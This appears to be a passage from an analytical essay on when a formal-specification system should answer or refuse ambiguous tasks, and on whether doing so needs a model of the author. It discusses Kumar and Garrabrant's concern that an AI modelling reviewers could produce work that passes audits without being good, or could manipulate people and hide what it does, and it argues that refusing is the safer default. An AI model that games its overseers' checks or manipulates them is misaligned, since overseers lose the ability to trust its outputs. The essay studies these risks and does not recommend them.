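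The method also allows for errors in the examples. If one of the six might be wrong, a rule can return "yes" from 2.5 onward with a single change, which is to ignore the "no" at 3. Both numbers are then 1, and the system also refuses at 2.5.

Blum and Saless prove that this method eventually answers nearly everything if the examples come from the same random source as later inputs and enough examples fall near each change. The number of examples needed is roughly proportional to the number of changes in the true rule divided by the share of inputs the method may refuse. They concede that the guarantees can take a great deal of computation in general.

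The result also depends on how the designer measures complexity. Another of Blum and Saless's measures defines an answer's complexity as one divided by the distance from the input to the nearest example with a different answer, so an answer is more natural when that example is farther away. The input 4 is a distance of 2 from the nearest "yes" and 1 from the nearest "no", so the complexity is 1/2 for answering "no" and 1 for answering "yes". With this measure, the system answers "no" where it previously refused.

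For formal tasks, the natural measure of complexity might be program length. Weak specifications often have a very short solution that nobody wants, such as a sorting program that always returns the empty list, so c_low would be tiny, while the intended program might be much longer. A user who sets the limit between the two would get the unwanted program with what looks like a guarantee. The guarantee doesn't apply, because the intended program is at least as complex as c_high, but the user may not know that.

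### What each threshold needs

The table shows what a designer or user must supply for each threshold if the system decides input by input. To accept or refuse a whole specification by Chow's rule, the system also needs weights on the inputs. Every threshold also needs a numerical limit or some other cutoff, except the first, the plain form of Chow's rule, and the worst-case rules when refusal has a cost. Whether supplying these things amounts to modeling the author is a separate question.

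| Threshold | Equivalence standard | Weights on inputs | Weights on readings | Cost ratio | Complexity measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any second solution | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Number of solutions | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Share of inputs that differ | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Size of the difference | Yes, as a distance | No | No | No | No |
| Probability of being right (Chow's rule) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
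| Target error rate or coverage | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, a target instead | No |
| Worst loss or regret | Yes | No | No, only a list of readings | Yes | No |
| Complexity gap | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

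## Can the threshold be set without a model of the author?

A designer can set the threshold at zero, as Djinnlang does, without knowing anything about the person who wrote the task. A more tolerant threshold depends on which differences matter and how bad a mistake would be, and a formal specification usually includes neither. But the system doesn't have to infer these by modeling the author, because the author can state them or the designers can fix them in advance for everyone. Both options make the system somewhat less useful.

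### Why avoid modeling people

Kumar and Garrabrant argued for caution about human models in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), a blog post about the safety of highly capable AI. By human models they mean models of what people value, prefer or approve of, and of other aspects of human thinking. In one of their examples, an AI system designs a transit network for a new city. Its developers test it on invented cities, and the designs look good. If the system doesn't model people, this is fairly strong evidence that the designs are good. If it does, it may have found designs that appeal to the reviewers but would serve passengers badly.

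Suppose, for example, that 80 of 100 designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. They then approve 72 good designs and 4 bad ones, so an approved design has about a 95% chance of being good. If the system can predict the reviewers well enough to make every design pass, approval no longer carries any information, and the chance falls back to 80%.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject. They concede that avoiding human models doesn't fully remove the problem. When reviewers reject a design, the developers change the system and try again, which also favors designs that get past the reviewers. But developers can do this only so many times, while a system with a model of the reviewers can apply that model to every design it considers.

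They also worry that a bug could make a system pursue the opposite of its goal, which would probably be worse when the goal describes human preferences than when it describes puzzles. A system that can predict people's mistakes could also more easily manipulate them or hide what it is doing. More speculatively, a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

For formal tasks, a proof checker audits programs without relying on human judgment, so knowing what people like doesn't help a system get an incorrect program accepted. But the checker accepts every solution the specification permits, and only the specification's author can judge the choice among them. If the system picks the solution the author is most likely to approve, the author's judgment becomes less informative, as in the transit example.

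Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to make good use of a system without human models. People would have to turn useful tasks into precise ones, either alone or with tools that don't model people, and explicit specifications usually leave out things their authors care about. Modeling people may also be the best way to do some tasks. Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider their arguments decisive, but they want more practical research on systems without human models.

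A critic argues in a comment on the post that avoiding human models necessarily loses a lot of performance. Picking out the behavior people want from all possible behaviors takes many bits of information, each of which halves the remaining possibilities. The most useful systems will be those that obtain the most bits about what people want, and such systems will understand people well even if nobody built an explicit model of them into the system.

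For a formal task, the loss depends on how many of the bits that matter are missing from the specification. A correct and unambiguous specification is missing none. The request to split 30 pupils into equal teams leaves about 27 bits unspecified, none of which matter to the teacher, though all 27 would matter to an author with one particular split in mind. According to the comment, formal specifications might be an exception to its argument, but there is probably a limit on how useful such systems can be.

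### The argument that it is impossible

The argument against a threshold without a model of the author has three premises:

1. A useful threshold must ignore some differences between solutions.
2. Which differences it can ignore depends on what the output is for.
3. What the output is for is a fact about the author.

It concludes that a useful threshold requires a model of the author.

Even Djinnlang must ignore some differences, and its uniqueness proof ignores running time and memory use. Its designers made that decision once, for all authors, although it doesn't suit someone whose cryptographic code could leak a key through its timing.

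The premise about purpose is also mostly right, but the purpose is sometimes part of the formal task. Suppose a program finds the common elements of two lists and then passes the result to another program, g, which counts them. The outputs [2, 3] and [3, 2] differ, but g returns 2 for both. A solver can check whether this holds in general by looking for values that satisfy

F ∧ F[x := y] ∧ g(x) ≠ g(y)

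This is the test that compares two copies of a specification F, except that it compares g's results on the two outputs instead of the outputs themselves. If g gives the same result for any x and y that F allows for the same input, the system can ignore the difference between them without knowing anything about the author. Leino's example of the pivot in a sorting algorithm works the same way. The method is limited because a person or a machine eventually uses the final result, and the specification seldom describes that use.

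The premise that the purpose is a fact about the author is the least accurate of the three. A doctor needs random treatment groups because of how clinical trials work, whatever the doctor believes or wants. A system could take this requirement from a published standard for trials, but it would still have to know that the task concerns a trial, which it can't learn from the constraints alone.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises show that the threshold depends on information about the author, but the system can receive that information without inferring it. A thermostat's setting also depends on what temperature its owner wants, and the owner supplies that by turning a dial.

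### The same text from two authors

The argument is right about a rule that uses only the text of the specification. Suppose two people submit the same specification for rounding to whole numbers, and it leaves open how to round halves. One is writing a quiz game, and the other is programming a medicine pump. For each of them, there is a 90% chance that the leading reading, rounding halves up, is the intended one. A refusal is a loss of 1 for either author. A wrong answer is a loss of 5 for the game's author and 100 for the pump's author.

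If the system answers with the leading reading, the expected cost is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the game and 0.1 × 100 = 10 for the pump. It should therefore answer the game's author and refuse the pump's author. But a rule that uses only the text has to treat them alike:

| Policy | Cost for the game | Cost for the pump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer both | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Refuse both | 1 | 1 | 2 |
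| Answer the game, refuse the pump | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Choosing at random doesn't help, because the expected total then falls between 2 and 10.5. Better reasoning by the system about the text can't reduce the total to 1.5, because the difference between the authors isn't in the text.

The calculation also shows that refusing both authors loses only 0.5 more than the best policy, while answering both loses 9 more. The loss from needlessly refusing a task is limited to that of a single refusal, but the loss from answering has no upper limit. Not knowing the author is therefore a strong objection to a system that guesses when in doubt, but a fairly weak one to a system that refuses.

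A system that demands exact uniqueness would refuse both authors. It needs no information about either one, because it uses neither the 90% nor the harm a mistake would do. But it would also refuse every ambiguous task from an author whom a wrong answer would barely harm.

### Letting the author declare it

Each author could instead state, along with the task, how bad a mistake would be. Chow's rule would then set the threshold at 0.8 for the game and 0.99 for the pump. At 90% confidence, the system would answer the game's author and refuse the pump's author, which is the best policy in the table.

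This works only if the system follows the declaration, and language models often don't. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models the penalty for a wrong answer and varied it from 0.1 to 100 points. The models answered nearly everything even at the highest penalties. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points, and their refusal rates also stayed flat.

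A high refusal rate also doesn't show that a model is following the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average refusal rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased refusals, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point.

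In a further test, Moon gave the models both numbers they needed, the probability that an answer was correct and the threshold. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Two somewhat larger models scored 0.31 and 0.46. All of these models are weaker than today's best. The training method of He and colleagues does make a model respond to a stated threshold, but at a threshold of 0.9 its answers are still less accurate than requested.

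A few lines of code can make the comparison instead. Wang, Zhou and colleagues did this using the confidence their models reported. On a very hard set of exam questions, with penalties of 10 or more, all ten models scored better this way than when they made their own decisions. But because the models were too confident, all ten still scored below zero, and a system that refused every question would have scored exactly zero.

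Moon corrected the models' confidence using questions with known answers, then applied the threshold outside the model. As the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.75 and then 0.9, the share of questions answered fell from 46% to 17% and then 4%. But a correction learned from one collection of questions didn't always work on another. In one case, at a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than it would have by refusing every question.

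Ambiguous formal tasks also require estimating the probability that the author would accept an answer, whereas the probability in these experiments concerns a fact, such as who wrote a book. An author who declares only how bad a mistake would be leaves the system to estimate what they want. The 90% in the rounding example can come only from knowledge of that author or of people who write similar specifications.

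The system doesn't need a model of the author if the author can declare what may vary. If the teacher could write "any equal split will do", the system could return any equal split without estimating the probability of a wrong answer or the harm it would do. The doctor would leave the phrase out, and the system would refuse. Djinnlang has no such declaration for the output of a function, but one would be easy to define. It would replace the uniqueness proof with a proof that all the solutions differ only in the ways the author has allowed.

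### When the author doesn't know what to declare

Authors can't declare choices they haven't noticed. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an instruction to copy a file from /path/a to /path/b in Ansible, a language for managing remote computers from a central one. The instruction could mean copying within the remote computer, from the central computer to the remote one, or in the other direction. The researchers meant a copy within the remote computer, but all six language models they tried wrote only programs that copied from the central computer.

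Councilman and colleagues' solution is to have the user check twice. The user first reads a formal version of the request in an English-like language. A verifier then compares each generated program with that version and lists the choices the program made that the request left open. In their notation, the user's intent is a set U of acceptable programs, and the formal request allows a larger set S. The verifier can establish that a program is in S, but not that it is in U. They conclude that only the user can establish the latter, and they present this as a property of the problem rather than a design choice.

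Their verifier, Astrogator, rejected 856 of 926 incorrect programs. Of the 70 it accepted, 61 would have worked under additional assumptions, and the researchers say the verifier's output would let a user spot those assumptions. For example, five accepted programs for creating a directory assigned it to a user account that didn't exist. Astrogator's output showed that the account had to exist and would own the directory.

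This suggests that a system can handle most unstated choices without predicting which ones the user wants. But the experiment accepted every program that satisfied the formal request and didn't include the final check by a user, so we don't know whether users would notice the 61 unwanted assumptions. The test also had only 21 tasks.

The division of work fits Kumar and Garrabrant's concern well. The user's check is an audit, and it is more informative if the system hasn't chosen the program, or the wording of the list, to win the user's approval. Checking takes time that the user would save if the system predicted their wishes.

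### Fixing constants for everyone

Designers can also choose one cost ratio for all authors, much as some exam boards set one penalty for all candidates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* mentions several national exams that have deducted points for wrong answers. The paper also points out that if an AI system's users don't state a threshold, no single model can be best for all of them unless it is always right.

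The rounding example shows how much a constant can lose. Let f be the share of authors who are programming pumps, with the rest writing games. If the system always answers, the average cost is

0.5 × (1 − f) + 10 × f = 0.5 + 9.5f

If the system always refuses, its average cost per task is 1, so always answering is better only if f is below 1/19, or about 5.3%. At exactly that share, both policies average 1, while a system that knew which kind of author it was serving would average about 0.53. With a well-chosen constant, this difference of about 0.47 is the largest possible for any mix of these two kinds of author.

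Minimizing the average loss can leave a few authors much worse off than the rest. If 4% of authors are programming pumps, the average is lowest, at 0.88, when the system answers everyone, but each pump author then has an expected loss of 10. Designers who care about the worst-affected authors would choose refusal, even though it doubles the loss for most authors. Designers also have to know the mix of authors, and a constant threshold that suits today's authors may be wrong once other people start using the system.

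Some developers build a fixed threshold into a language model during training. A method described by He and colleagues gives 1 point for a right answer, deducts 1 point for a wrong one and gives nothing for a refusal, which trains the model to answer when it has more than an even chance of being right. Serving authors with a different cost ratio usually means retraining the model or switching to another one.

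### Constants and models

Whether such a constant counts as a model of the author depends partly on how "model" is defined. A cost ratio of 10 does represent something about what authors want, but it is the same for every author, and the system doesn't work it out from the task. The practical question is whether Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons for caution apply to such a constant.

The objections to modeling the author mostly don't apply to a threshold set by a fixed cost ratio. The concern about audits is that the system's output depends too closely on the judgment people use to check it. A constant that makes a mistake ten times as bad as a refusal doesn't help the system find a program that looks right to the author but isn't. It doesn't help with manipulation either, because it contains no information about how anyone will respond. A bug in the constant can still do harm. For instance,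 if someone types 0.1 instead of 10, the system might never refuse and so make more mistakes, but this wouldn't make it deceptive.

A component fixed at design time can still be unsafe in this sense. Designers could train a neural network on millions of records of which programs people accepted, freeze it, and use its output as the threshold. The network would be the same for every author and would never change while the system ran. But it would be a model of human approval, and Kumar and Garrabrant give a very similar model as an example of what worries them. How well a component predicts what people will approve or overlook matters more than when it was built.

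By that standard, a single cost ratio and a public convention, such as returning the smallest solution, are at one extreme. The complexity measure used to find the complexity gap is also usually harmless, though designers may choose it because it matches the programs people tend to write. A ranking of programs learned from users' choices is further along, and a system that builds a profile of each author is at the other extreme.

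Constants can also gradually come to reflect information about people. If designers lower the cost ratio whenever authors complain about refusals, they are adjusting the system to win approval. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this weaker kind of pressure as hard to avoid. If software instead adjusts many settings automatically after every task, those settings become much more like a model of the authors.

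Even if the threshold needs no model of the author, the rest of the system may still contain one. In Djinnlang, a language model writes the programs and proofs, and language models learn from vast amounts of human writing. Kumar and Garrabrant expect a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Djinnlang's uniqueness rule still helps, because it prevents the language model from using what it knows about people to choose the output. The language model can still choose how the program works internally and how long it takes.

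A complete ban on modeling people may be easier to check than a partial one. Inspectors who look inside a system might be able to tell whether it is reasoning about geometry or about people, but it is probably much harder to tell whether it is reasoning about people to help them or to manipulate them. The simpler check is useless if the system needs to predict its author's wishes, even for a good purpose.

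### What a task reveals about its author

The two-author calculation assumes that the texts are identical, but real texts often contain clues about their authors. A teacher might name the set to be split `pupils`, and a doctor might name it `patients`. The names don't affect which solutions satisfy the constraints, but a language model that read `patients` would probably recognize a clinical trial and choose a random split. Kumar and Garrabrant warn that even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers.

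Designers can remove many of these clues with a simple program that deletes comments and replaces every name with `x1`, `x2` and so on, without changing the meaning of the specification. But helpful names probably make it easier for a language model to write the program and its proof. Removing the clues would also remove the only sign that the doctor's task needs special care.

Other clues are part of the task itself. The hours-minutes-seconds specification contains the numbers 3,600 and 60, which nobody can remove without changing the task. A system that knows about clocks could conclude that the author wants (0, 5, 0) for 300 seconds, not (0, 4, 60). It would rely mostly on public knowledge about clocks, but it would also have to assume that the author wants a normal clock reading and allowed 60 seconds by mistake, which is a small model of the author.

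A rule can exclude even that assumption, whatever the system knows. If the rule requires a proof of uniqueness, recognizing a clock doesn't help, because (0, 4, 60) still satisfies the constraints. If the rule instead depends on how likely the author is to accept an answer, every clue becomes useful, and a better system will make more use of them. A system with a threshold based on probability therefore has an incentive to model the author, even if nobody asked it to.

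The system can also learn about an author from how they respond to a refusal. Suppose the author of the time conversion receives a refusal, changes ≤ 60 to < 60 and submits the task again. By comparing the two versions, the system can learn what this author meant and what kind of mistake they make. Designers can prevent this by having the system start every task with no memory of earlier ones, but then it also can't learn what an author means by "normalize", even if they have already explained it five times.

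### What knowing the author is worth

In *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps for an assistant to remember what a user meant before. Their example is "normalize", which can mean rescaling numbers to run from 0 to 1, so that 0, 5 and 10 become 0, 0.5 and 1. It can also mean expressing each number as a distance from the average in standard deviations, which turns the same numbers into about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. An assistant that remembers which meaning the user intended doesn't have to ask again.

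Their benchmark, CAPA, consists of 600 conversations between coding assistants and simulated users. The researchers took short, fully specified programming problems and removed or obscured some of the information. Each simulated user did this consistently, for example by always leaving out the same kind of detail. The assistant had up to eight turns to ask questions or submit code, and hidden tests helped determine whether the code was right.

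Twelve language models attempted 300 of the conversations, with and without five earlier conversations from the same user. The earlier conversations raised the share of tasks solved on the first turn by an average of 15.6 percentage points. The share solved within eight turns rose by only 6.8 points, because the models could often get the missing information by asking. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most on the first turn, from 24.3% to 60.3%.

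These gains didn't all come from knowing the individual. For three models, the researchers also tried earlier conversations from other users. They separately gave two of the models the original problems with nothing removed. The table shows the share of tasks solved on the first turn:

| Model | No history | Other users' history | Same user's history | Complete description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
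| GPT-5.5 | 2.3% | 29.0% | 31.0% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.3% | 15.7% | 17.7% | 91.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18.7% | 34.7% | 46.7% | Not tested |

GPT-5.5 got about 93% of its improvement from other users' conversation history, and GLM-5.2 got 57%. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved little with either other users' history or the right user's. Averaged over the three models, other users' history added about 14 points, and replacing it with the right user's history added another 5. If this held for formal tasks, information about authors in general would help more than information about the particular author, and designers could build in much of that general information beforehand.

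That conclusion is uncertain because the users were simulated. Each was unclear in two ways drawn from the same list of six, so any two users had roughly a 60% chance of sharing at least one. Real people may have less in common, which would make other users' history less helpful. They are probably less consistent too, which would make their own history less helpful. The tasks were also in English, where missing information is much more common than in a finished formal specification.

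The last column of the table is more encouraging for a system that doesn't model the author. With a complete description in the request, GPT-5.5 solved 89% of the problems on the first turn, nearly three times as many as with the user's history of five earlier conversations. The two figures come from slightly different sets of problems, but that can't explain such a large gap. The benchmark doesn't measure how much work it would take the user to write down the missing details.
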